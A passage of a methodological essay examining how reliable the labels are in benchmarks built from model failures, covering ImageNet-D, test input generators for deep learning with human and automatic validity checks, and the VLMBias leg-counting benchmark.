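The 90% figure is harder to check. If the generator draws the wrong object in a setting that suggests the right one, CLIP may still give the intended label. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also encodes its prompts with a model closely related to CLIP, so the two may make some of the same errors, and the surrogates would then fail on fewer of the mislabelled images. The reviewer's error rates here are also hypothetical, although software engineering researchers have measured how often generated images that make a model fail are invalid.

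*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of a related effect in text. Phang and colleagues used 18 language models in turn to remove the easy examples from four datasets. In the two datasets that recorded five annotators' votes per example, stronger models left examples on which the annotators had agreed less. Agreement was always high on the examples removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, but a test made up of them depends heavily on the labels people dispute most.

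### A penalty for resembling the surrogates

Selecting images that the surrogates get wrong also lowers the scores of new models that make similar mistakes, even if every label is right. The surrogates themselves score zero on the selected images by construction. Suppose that the surrogates all misclassify the same 3% of the pool and that two new models each misclassify 5% of it. If one new model repeats 80% of the surrogates' shared failures and the other repeats 40%, they score 20% and 60% on the selected images, although they are equally accurate on the pool.

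Similar models can fail on many of the same images. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Models first trained on a larger dataset failed on 39% to 53%, though this may be because they are better models. Phang and colleagues found that almost every language model dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose, when its own pretrained version was used to filter the test examples.

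In ImageNet-D the penalty should mainly affect models related to CLIP, since three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, but its size is hard to determine. CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller version that was not a surrogate, scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D. The classifier ResNet-101, which has almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, scored 12.6%. But CLIP ViT-B/16 also did much better on ObjectNet, 54.9% against 32.3%, so its lead on ImageNet-D might have been larger without the penalty. Separating the penalty from this advantage would require each model's accuracy on the unselected pool, which Zhang and colleagues report only for ViT-L/14.

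Using a ResNet-50 as a surrogate seems to have lowered the scores of related models less. Another ResNet-50, presumably with different weights because it didn't score zero, reached 10.2%. That is between the scores of the smaller ResNet-34 and the larger ResNet-101, about where one would expect it if there were no penalty for resembling the surrogate.

The VLMs answer in free text, so Zhang and colleagues tested them differently, asking them to choose between the intended label and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest. CLIP had misclassified every image, so the wrong option was always CLIP's answer. Random guessing scores 50%. LLaVa scored 49.65% overall, but only 40.5% on textures and 36.3% on materials, so on those images it usually chose CLIP's answer over the label.

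LLaVa is a doubtful example of an unseen model because its image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates. MiniGPT-4, which has a different image encoder, scored 71.96%. But sharing a network with a surrogate can't fully explain LLaVa's lower score, because LLaVa-1.5 uses the high-resolution surrogate and scored 71.95%.

### What transfer to other models shows

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their images also fool models other than the surrogates. They built test sets from the shared failures of one to eight surrogates, then tested CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, which had not been used to select the images. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, though more slowly after the fourth. The failures therefore transferred to other models, and the final set reflects more than the peculiarities of the four surrogates used to build it.

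This doesn't show that the labels are valid, because mislabelled images transfer between models even better than hard ones. If a picture labelled "plunger" shows a racket, every model that recognises the racket will be marked wrong. Adding surrogate models also raises the share of mislabelled images, as the table above illustrates, so an accumulation of wrong labels would lower accuracy in the same way.

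Their other defence compares ImageNet-D with real photographs. They tested the same three models on the ImageNet images that all the surrogates got wrong, and the models found these photographs harder than ImageNet-D.

| Model | All of ImageNet | ImageNet's shared failures | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa (two options) | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
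| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated failures transfer about as well as natural ones. This would support the generated images' labels only if ImageNet's own shared failures were reliably labeled, and they are a poor standard for label reliability. Volkov and colleagues count about 12% of all ImageNet labels as wrong, and an expert review in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) led to an estimate closer to 20%. The share should be even higher among images that models get wrong.

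In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a model on about 20,000 ImageNet images for which experts had already recorded every valid label they could find. The model got 96.3% of them right, and five reviewers then examined each of its 676 apparent mistakes. They confirmed that one yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and searching for pictures of that city's taxis. In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), they decided that the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty.

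Those 298 images are about 1.5% of the set but almost half of the failures. This is close to the illustration above, in which 2% becomes 38%, although here the selection used a single model and the problems include ambiguous images as well as plain errors. The remaining 378 failures were real mistakes, and the reviewers considered about 41% of them obvious to a person who knew the class definitions. A set of failures can therefore contain many faulty labels and still show real weaknesses in a model.

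In an earlier study, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), raters also judged a significant share of the models' supposed mistakes to be correct. That share was much higher for mistakes under ImageNet's original labels than under a revised set, which suggests that better labels remove many of the false failures.

People checked ImageNet-D's images after the selection, while ImageNet's shared failures apparently got no new check, which may be one reason why models score lower on those photographs. Under the assumptions above, wrong labels can't explain most of ImageNet-D's difficulty. If 6% of the labels were wrong, a model that classified every image correctly would still score about 94%, far above CLIP ViT-B/16's 21.9%. Most of that gap must come from choosing images that similar models had already failed on.

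The researchers asked LLaVa to choose between the intended label and CLIP's answer, but asked people only about the intended label. They could have measured the label error by giving workers the same choice, without revealing which option was the intended label, to see how often CLIP was right. An option for "both" or "neither" would have covered the measuring cup that can serve as a ladle.

### After 2024

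The published scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current VLMs. Even among those models, small changes could alter the ranking. Zhang and colleagues point out that LLaVa-NeXT did worse on ImageNet-D than the older LLaVa-1.5 (64.76% against 71.95%), although it did better on other benchmarks. But in the supplement, a version of LLaVa-NeXT with the same language model as LLaVa-1.5 scored 72.9%.

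Label errors matter more as models improve. If 6% of the labels are wrong and a new model scores 90%, more than half of its apparent mistakes could be correct answers. No one appears to have published a relabelling of ImageNet-D that would show how many of its labels are wrong. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-D* describes a copy with 4,838 samples, three more than the paper reports.

Researchers still use test sets that consist of model failures. For example, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and other models on ImageNet-A. By contrast, *CNS-Bench* used models to remove generated images that no longer seemed to show their class. The filter used no ImageNet-trained models because the benchmark was going to test such models. On images that people had labelled, the filter removed 88% of those that did not show their class and 12% of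 the valid ones. A user study later found that about 1% of the images in the benchmark did not show their class.

This kind of filter can make a test too easy. A simpler filter that relied on CLIP alone removed 36% of the valid images, including many of the hard ones. A ResNet-50 appeared more robust on the images that remained than on the images people had selected.

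## Test generators in software engineering: human assessors against automatic checks

ImageNet-D picked failures from a pool of finished images, whereas software engineers often use a program to search for failures. This program, called a test input generator, starts from an image that a classifier gets right, such as a handwritten 5, and keeps changing it until the classifier's output changes. The changed image keeps the original label, so if the classifier now outputs "6", the program reports a failure.

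That report is mistaken if the changes have turned the 5 into a scribble that nobody would call a digit, or into a clear 6. Researchers therefore check whether an image is valid and whether it preserves its label. An image is valid if a person can confidently place it in one of the task's classes, here the ten digits, and it preserves its label if that class is the original one. The scribble is invalid, while the 6 is valid but has the wrong label, so the classifier that answered "6" was right.

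### Five generators and 220 assessors

Most developers of generators simply assumed that the label survived. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to check. They compared five generators:

- DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. DeepXplore lightens, darkens or covers parts of the picture, while DLFuzz adds faint noise.
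- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model and change the numbers from which it draws the picture.
- DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, bends them and redraws the digit.

The generators targeted classifiers for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from photographs) and ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 failures for each digit task, and all except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet, produced another 20 for ImageNet, making 1,080 images in total. Every digit image was supposed to show a 5 and every ImageNet image a pizza, so the results may not hold for other classes.

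The assessors were 220 Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings above 95%, who filled in 110 surveys. Two people judged each image, and each survey included one obvious image to catch careless workers. Workers chose an answer from a list instead of confirming a proposed label. For digits, the options were the ten digits and "not a digit". For ImageNet, they were pizza, the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella discarded the 166 images whose two assessors disagreed about validity, 134 of which were house numbers.

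In the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that the assessors judged valid. The second is the share of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
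| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Of the 914 remaining images, 90% were valid, but many of the valid images had changed class. Sinvad's house numbers show this most clearly. People could read 90% of them, but only 9% of the readable ones were still fives. Across all five generators, roughly 31% of the remaining house-number images were recognisable fives, so a benchmark that kept them all with the label "5" would have a label error of about 69%.

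Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it lets the generative model's internal values go outside the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents. But DLFuzz only adds faint noise and still lost half of its fives on SVHN. Some of that loss may come from the source pictures, which are 32 pixels wide and sometimes include neighbouring digits. The study doesn't report how well people read unaltered house numbers.

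### Why validators miss a changed label

Riccio and Tonella also compared the assessors with two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), where they found that three test generation techniques produced many invalid images. SelfOracle was originally a tool for detecting unusual situations in self-driving cars.

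Both rely on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The VAE learns from the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilds similar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The validator uses the rebuilding error to measure distance from the training data and rejects images above a threshold. SelfOracle's threshold would reject 0.01% of ordinary training images. DAIV also uses images from an unrelated set, such as clothing for the digit task, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

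The automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people judged 819 of the 914 images valid, so a filter that accepted everything would have agreed with them 90% of the time. Of the 95 images that people considered invalid, SelfOracle rejected 29 and DAIV rejected 40. The 29 that SelfOracle rejected were all black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus. SelfOracle rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, including 46 that people could read.

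These mistakes follow from the method. MNIST's training digits have a plain black background, so both validators rejected many of DeepXplore's digits with lighter backgrounds, although people could read them. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that the VAE learned to rebuild almost any texture. Both validators accepted all 80 ImageNet images, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks.

A validator of this kind can't detect a changed label because it receives the image without the label. If a 5 turns into a clean 1, it resembles many 1s in the training data, and the VAE reconstructs it well. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since it would reject genuine 1s too. Catching the change requires comparing the image with its intended label, and the classifier under test can't do that reliably because its answers are what the test is meant to check.

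### Better classifiers fail on worse images

Riccio and Tonella had found earlier that failures are more often invalid when the classifier is good. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), they ran DeepJanus on two versions of the same digit classifier, one 99.11% accurate and the other 84.34%. Mechanical Turk workers then looked at 90 failures from each. They did not recognise the original digit in 21 of the good classifier's failures and 8 of the weak one's. When they did name the right digit, their average confidence on a scale from −2 to 2 was 0.5 for the good classifier and 1.5 for the weak one.

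The search starts with a clear digit, such as a 5, and distorts it step by step. A weak classifier fails after a small change, when the image is still plainly a 5. A good classifier tolerates more distortion, so by the time it fails, people may no longer recognise the digit either. Stronger surrogates similarly leave a pool like ImageNet-D's with fewer valid failures among the mislabelled images.

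DeepJanus gave a similar result for a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator. A well-trained version of the system left its lane on 142 roads, but only 1 of them met American design guidelines for curves, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained version.

The digit experiment was small, and each image had one assessor, who had to choose a digit even if the picture showed none. The 21 and 8 images therefore include both scribbles and changed digits, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

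### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

The 2022 study compared complete tools, which differed in both their search methods and how they generated images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used one search method with three kinds of image generator. One was a VAE, which can also produce new images. Another was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The third was a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns noise into a picture step by step.

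The researchers started with 100 images for each generator and task and discarded those that the classifier already got wrong. In each of up to 250 rounds, a search randomly changed the numbers from which the generator produced each image and kept the versions that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the original class. The researchers ran the search once with small changes and once with larger ones.

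The human check followed the 2022 procedure. The 364 participants filled in 182 surveys, with two assessors per image, an obvious control image in each survey and a minimum approval rating of 95%. The tasks now included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, and two ImageNet classes. The table shows the results for the larger changes. Each cell gives the number of failures found, then how many were valid, then how many of the valid ones still showed the original class.

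| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

People confirmed 687 (62%) of these 1,104 apparent failures as valid, and 363 (33%) as both valid and correctly described by their original label. Smaller changes helped little, with 38% confirmed on both counts. The validity figures look worse than those from 2022 partly because this study counts images on which the assessors disagreed as unconfirmed, whereas the earlier study left them out. Some of the unconfirmed images may therefore be genuine failures that are hard to read.

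The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, perhaps because it was originally trained on colour images. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts of 37 and 5 give a ratio of about seven. The VAE's high rates on ImageNet are based on very few images, because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of its teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas.

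Specifying the class did not guarantee that the generated image matched its label. The GAN received the class name and the diffusion model received a text prompt, but only 23 of the GAN's 71 valid teddy bear images and 46 of the diffusion model's 82 still showed a teddy bear.

### Newer studies and validators

Some later studies report much better label preservation. *DILLEMA* (2025) used a diffusion model to edit ImageNet photographs, and Mechanical Turk workers judged that only 1 of 300 edited images had lost its label. But those 300 were a random sample of all the edited images, not just the ones that had made a classifier fail. The editing method was also different, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the sampling. On driving scenes, pedestrians were still present after editing in 11 of the 13 cases on which assessors agreed.

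Studies still differ in what they ask assessors. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors saw each image with its original class and said whether it was a valid example. They accepted 11 of 25 MNIST failures, and 80% when the generator stayed closer to typical digits. Both rates may be too high because the question asked assessors to confirm a label they had been given. *XMutant* (2025) instead asked people what the image showed, so a single answer established both whether it was a digit and whether it was the intended one. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) let assessors answer "unsure" and reported how often they did, which is more informative than discarding the unclear images.

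Automatic validators have improved by learning from people's verdicts. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports 97% average accuracy for a method that combines several measures of image similarity with some manual labelling. In *DeepNaqqal* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues trained a network on verdicts from the 2022 study and from 96 more assessors, who judged an enlarged set of ImageNet failures. The network's verdicts matched people's on 98.0% of MNIST images, 85.9% of SVHN images and 96.1% of ImageNet images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given a written definition of validity but no examples, reached 78.2%, 75.2% and 92.2%.

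By the 2022 counts, most of the images are valid, so accepting everything would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. DeepNaqqal beats this baseline by about two points on MNIST and five on SVHN, while all six validators in the comparison, including GPT-5.1, score below it. DeepNaqqal predicts only whether an image is valid, not whether its label still holds, so it would probably accept a 5 that has become a clean 1.

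*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) also checks the label. It changes the image, the text or both in a question for a vision-language model (VLM). A second VLM, Llama-4-Maverick, then compares the changed question with the original and its known answer, and judges whether that answer is still correct, has changed or no longer makes sense. It is not given the tested model's answer. Of 148,314 apparent failures, it confirmed 81.7% and rejected 14.8% because the correct answer had changed.

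Nine graduate students then checked a sample without knowing the VLM's verdicts. Two judged each case, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld between 88.8% and 94.6% of the failures the VLM had confirmed, depending on the task and the kind of change. So an automatic check that knows the original answer can catch many changed labels, but human assessors still reject some of the failures it confirms.

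### Checking where an edit changed the picture

A program can check an edited photograph by comparing it with the original. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, use such a check when testing whether VLMs' explanations match what is in the image. They prompt a VLM to answer a question and explain its answer, then edit the feature given in the explanation and prompt it again. For example, if the explanation for answering "rugby" is that the ball is oval, an image editor replaces the ball with a round soccer ball. The model fails if its new explanation still mentions the oval shape.

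A botched edit would make this test unfair, so a program checks each one:

1. A language model reads the edit instruction and names the object to change.
2. A detector finds the object and a second model traces its outline, with a small margin. For an added object they use the edited picture, otherwise the original.
3. The program aligns the two pictures and marks every pixel where the colour or local structure has clearly changed.
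4. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and less than 30% of those outside it.

If an edit fails, the editor gets one more try, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. The researchers exclude the rest.

Two annotators judged 128 edits for comparison with the program. The program agreed with one of them on 115 edits and with the other on 122, while they agreed with each other on only 111. If every verdict was a plain yes or no, both annotators contradicted the program on one edit. But Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 the program had rejected. The agreement could be the same even if it had accepted all of them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it catches bad edits.

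The check also allows a lot of unintended change. If the ball covers 2% of the picture, up to 29% of the picture can change elsewhere, about fifteen times the ball's area. The changes could include a second object that affects the answer.

The program measures only where pixels changed, so an image can pass without the requested change. For example, a ball can pass if it has changed colour but is still oval, and a dog that was supposed to get a fifth leg can pass if the editor only redrew one of the existing four. People still have to check whether the requested feature is there, whether the count is right and whether anything else in the picture has changed the correct answer.

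The scoring step doesn't catch these errors either. A language model grades the answers using the written edit instructions and is prompted to assume that every edit succeeded. If the ball is still oval, the grader marks a VLM wrong for correctly describing it as oval.

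## VLMBias: animals with one leg too many

VLMBias, the benchmark that contains the five-legged dogs, relies on people alone to check whether each edit produced the right number of legs. Vo and colleagues built it to test whether VLMs count what a picture shows or repeat what they learned in training about familiar things. It has 1,392 images in seven tasks. Image generators produced the images for two tasks, animals and brand logos. Code drew the other five: flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids of small shapes.

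### From 100 animals to 91

The researchers made the animal pictures in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals with two or four legs, all long enough to see clearly.
2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each animal from the side, walking in a natural setting with every leg visible.
3. The same model tried four times to add a leg to the middle of the body, and people kept one good result per animal.
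4. The researchers saved each approved picture at three sizes, with a longer side of 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels.

This left 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five) in 273 image files, three per animal. A few of the 91 overlap. For example, the set has both a gnu and a wildebeest, which are the same animal. Each model answers two counting questions about each file, so a single mislabelled animal affects six of its answers.

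Vo and colleagues describe the inspection only briefly. They don't report how many people took part, how many attempts they rejected or how often two people agreed about the same picture.

We can roughly estimate the acceptance rate from the nine missing animals. If each is missing because all four attempts failed, and every attempt had the same chance *p* of acceptance, then (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.09 and *p* is about 45%. The average would be higher if some animals were much easier to edit than others, or if the researchers dropped some of the nine for another reason. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' annotators accepted 36% of the pictures with a changed number of legs.

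If the acceptance rate was 45%, some labels could be wrong. If the reviewer was like the fairly careful one in the earlier examples, who accepts 90% of good images and 5% of bad ones, then the generator succeeded 47% of the time and 5.8% of the accepted images are mislabelled, which would be about five of the 91 animals. Picking the clearest of several accepted pictures should reduce the error, but under the same assumptions, about a third of the animals had only one accepted picture.

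### Scores that wrong labels could also produce

Vo and colleagues first posted their results in May 2025, after testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models gave the right number of legs in 58 of 2,730 answers (2.12%), and 52 of those 58 came from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Sonnet got none right. Of all answers, 94.14% were the animal's usual number of legs, and the remaining 3.74% were some other wrong number. Yet the models made no mistakes on 66 unaltered images from six of the seven tasks.

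These results suggest that the models gave each animal's usual number of legs without counting, but failed edits would have produced the same pattern. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had never added a leg and the inspectors had accepted every picture, a model that counted perfectly would have scored 0% on the images labeled as altered and 100% on the unaltered ones.

Models that point at what they count provide some independent evidence that the labels are correct. Moondream-2B, a small open model, returns a location for each object it finds, and the number of locations matched the label in 74.4% of its answers about the animals. Molmo-72B, a larger open model, pointed only some of the time, and when it did, 90.1% of its answers about the animals matched the label. A model that marks legs one by one is unlikely to mark five on a four-legged dog, although it may mistake a tail for a leg, as people do.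 Molmo's figure could be too high if it pointed more often when the legs were easy to see. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a VLM's image encoder. It told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, though it may have detected traces of the editing rather than the extra leg.

Later models did not do much better when they had to answer directly. In the 2026 version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 4.76% on the animals and xAI's Grok-4 scored 2.56%. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested 14 VLMs on the same pictures. GPT-5.2 scored 4.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%. Molmo2-8B, a small model from a newer generation of Molmo, scored highest at 20.9%.

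Alam also turned the pictures upside down and asked for the number of "items", with each visible leg counting as one item. GPT-5.2 then scored 39.9%. Neither change affects the number of legs, so the extra leg was probably visible in many pictures for which the model had given the usual number. In a related test, Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two labelled examples and a warning that the animal had an unusual number of legs. It gave neither the usual number nor the intended label in 79% of its answers, so it wasn't just detecting something odd and adding one, which would also have produced the right answer.

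All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly counted the legs of a six-legged cat. The cat was drawn using code, with an ellipse for a body, straight lines for legs and the words "Count carefully!" printed underneath. Its legs are much easier to count than those of a photorealistic puma with a fifth leg among the other four.

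### What people counted in two seconds

The most direct evidence for the labels comes from a study in which 78 people counted legs in the same pictures. Each person saw ten images, five altered and five ordinary, for a fixed time between 0.2 and 2 seconds. They read the question first, and after the picture disappeared they had unlimited time to choose an answer from a list.

| Viewing time | Participants | Altered animals: correct | Altered animals: usual number given | Ordinary animals: correct |
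|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 31 | 84 of 90 |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 | 79 of 80 |
| 1 second | 28 | 116 of 140 (83%) | 20 | 137 of 140 |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 75 of 80 (93.75%) | 4 | 80 of 80 |

Vo and colleagues report percentages, and the counts in the table are calculated from those percentages and the number of participants. Their figure of 96.88% for the two-second group is an average across the altered and ordinary animals.

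The 93.75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 80 answers as independent although they came from only 16 people.

The participants didn't know the intended label, so the study comes close to blind labelling. But they may have expected extra legs, because half the pictures they saw were altered and they took part through the project's own website.

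The study also gives an upper limit on how many labels are wrong. If an "altered" animal really had the usual number of legs, a person who counted correctly would give that number and be marked wrong. In the two-second group this happened at most four times in 80, or 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 12%. Some or all of those four answers may have come from people who overlooked the extra leg, which is plausible because the usual number became a less common answer with each increase in viewing time. A group with unlimited time would have helped to separate oversights from wrong labels, because most people would eventually have found the extra leg, while wrong labels would still have produced errors.

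Results for each picture would also help. If the five wrong answers are about five animals that other people counted correctly, they are probably slips, but if three people saw the stork and all counted two legs, its label is probably wrong. The two-second group alone is too small for this. If the study chose pictures at random, about 37 of the 91 altered animals never appeared in that group and another 34 appeared only once. All four groups together gave 390 answers about altered animals, or 4.3 per animal, which would be enough to pick out suspicious pictures to recheck.

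Vo and colleagues conclude that their altered images are not inherently ambiguous. The study supports this only for the 91 pictures that passed inspection, because the participants saw no others. The inspectors had already removed the images they considered poor or debatable, leaving pictures whose legs were easy to count. The participants' accuracy therefore doesn't show how often the generator failed, how many good pictures the inspectors discarded or how well people would do on a new batch from the same generator. Anyone who reused the procedure to make new images would have to check those labels again.

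The study also covered only animals. The altered logo in the car pictures can be very small, and the same five models scored 0.44% on car logos, compared with 17.57% on shoe logos. The researchers checked the logos before they saved the pictures at three sizes. The prongs of a five-pronged Maserati trident may be clear in the original but hard to count once the whole car is 384 pixels wide. Without answers from people, it is difficult to say how much of the models' failure on cars is due to bias toward the usual logo and how much to small details.

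### When 5% of wrong labels matters

The guess about the inspection and the study with people are both compatible with about 5% of the labels being wrong. If 5% of the altered animals actually had the usual number of legs, correcting their labels would raise the models' average score in the 2025 results only from 2.1% to 7.1%, even if the models had counted all of those animals correctly. About 98% of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole shortfall, and then people could hardly have matched 75 of 80 labels.

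As with ImageNet-D, wrong labels matter much more for a good model. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about one in twenty apparent mistakes by a model scoring 2% would be a correct answer, but possibly all the apparent mistakes by a model scoring 95% would be. Wrong labels can also change the ranking, because models may differ in what they answer when the extra leg is missing from the image. The table shows four hypothetical models on a set with this error rate.

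| Hypothetical model | Valid images correct | Mislabelled images on which it gives the intended label | True accuracy | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts perfectly | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Overlooks a few extra legs | 97% | 0% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Counts well but expects an extra leg when in doubt | 98% | 60% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Always adds one to the usual number | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

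The third model counts less accurately than the first two but scores higher than both. The fourth can answer correctly without looking at the legs, by adding one to the usual number, because every altered animal has exactly one extra. Newer models could plausibly do this, since the pictures and answers have been public since 2025 and may be in their training data. Mixing in ordinary animals, as the study with people did, would expose a model that always adds one, but not the third model if it is biased toward reporting an extra leg only when it detects signs of editing.

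With only 91 animals, each mislabelled one can move a score by 1.1 points, so two or three such errors could swap the ranks of two models that differ by two points near the top. One person spending ten seconds on each picture could recount the legs of all 91 animals in about 15 minutes without seeing the labels, as reviewers did for some 2026 counting benchmarks.

### What the generator could not draw

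Even if every label is right, the set represents only animals that the generator could alter convincingly. The appendix lists the 91 animals that remained but not the nine that dropped out, so it isn't clear what those nine have in common. The prompts had also narrowed the selection before anyone inspected a picture, by asking for animals with long legs, seen from the side, with all legs visible. This leaves out tortoises, dogs lying down, and the many ordinary photographs in which one leg hides another.

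Clear pictures should make counting easier, so this selection can't explain why the models scored so low. If a model scored 95%, though, the selection would be a problem, because that score would apply only to pictures where the legs are easy to see.

Another kind of selection could hide part of the models' bias. An image generator is also biased, and it is probably worst at altering the things that appear most often in one form in its training data. If VLMs are most biased about those same things, the images that would have fooled them most reliably were never made. This effect is probably small for the animals, because the set includes the dog, the cat, the horse and the cow.

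The logos show the problem more clearly. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. A benchmark limited to what this generator could draw might have had no altered Audi. The researchers instead had GPT-4o draw the five-ring logo separately, then placed it by hand on pictures of cars. They did the same for a Mercedes star with four points and a Maserati trident with five prongs.

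Adding the logos by hand filled the gap, but it also means that one mistake can affect many car pictures. Each brand has 15 pictures, one for every combination of five body types and three colours, and they apparently share one altered logo. If someone had miscounted the prongs on the trident, all 15 Maserati pictures would be mislabelled. However, checking one drawing carefully is easier than checking 15 small logos. The researchers could also have edited the nine missing animals by hand, pasting in a leg wherever the generator failed to draw one. Testing models on those nine would have shown whether they are unusually hard.

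### Other model families and images drawn by code

An image generator and a tested model from the same company may share training data and tendencies, so a poor result could reflect a shared weakness. Vo and colleagues reply that models from different families failed in the same way. On the animal images, which a Google model had edited, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number of legs every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so 97% of the time. On the logo images, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn, GPT-4.1 still gave the usual answer 89% of the time.

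This makes it unlikely that a shared family is the main cause of the failures, though it may have a smaller effect. The three OpenAI models scored between 7.6% and 9.3% on the logos, while Gemini scored 2.0% and Sonnet 2.7%. On the flags, which no image generator had altered, the OpenAI models did worse on average than the other two. Perhaps they read logos drawn by a related model more accurately, or perhaps they are better with logos in general. Since each task used mainly one generator, the published results can't separate these explanations. A comparison in which both generators altered the same animals and logos could separate them.

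The comparison between families also doesn't test the labels, because mislabelled images cost models from every company points, as with ImageNet-D.

The images drawn by code are a better control because a script that adds a row to a Sudoku grid produces ten rows every time, so nobody has to check whether an image generator left the grid unchanged. The table compares the tasks but leaves out the optical illusions, because half of those images are unaltered. For the grids of small shapes, the "expected answer" is the number that would fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

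| Task | Source of the images | Correct (five models, 2025) | Usual or expected answer | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Image generator | 2.1% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | Image generators, some placed by hand | 6.1% | 93.0% | 15.0% |
| Flags | Code | 9.3% | 88.9% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | Code | 26.3% | 67.9% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | Code | 2.3% | 93.5% | 18.2% |
| Grids of small shapes | Code | 22.4% | 43.5% | 18.2% |

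The results for game boards are almost the same as those for animals, although the labels of the boards are practically certain. Models therefore do give the usual answer even when the picture plainly contradicts it, and wrong labels aren't needed to explain such a result. But the board results don't show that any particular animal is labeled correctly. The comparison is also imperfect because counting the 20 lines of an enlarged Go board is much harder than counting five legs. A model that can't count that many lines may give the usual number instead, whereas with legs it seems not to count at all.

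Code guarantees what is in an image file, but not that a viewer can see it. The largest grids have 12 cells on each side, so at the smallest image size each cell is at most 32 pixels wide, and it may contain up to six small circles. Nobody in the human study counted those circles, so the benchmark has no human score for them.

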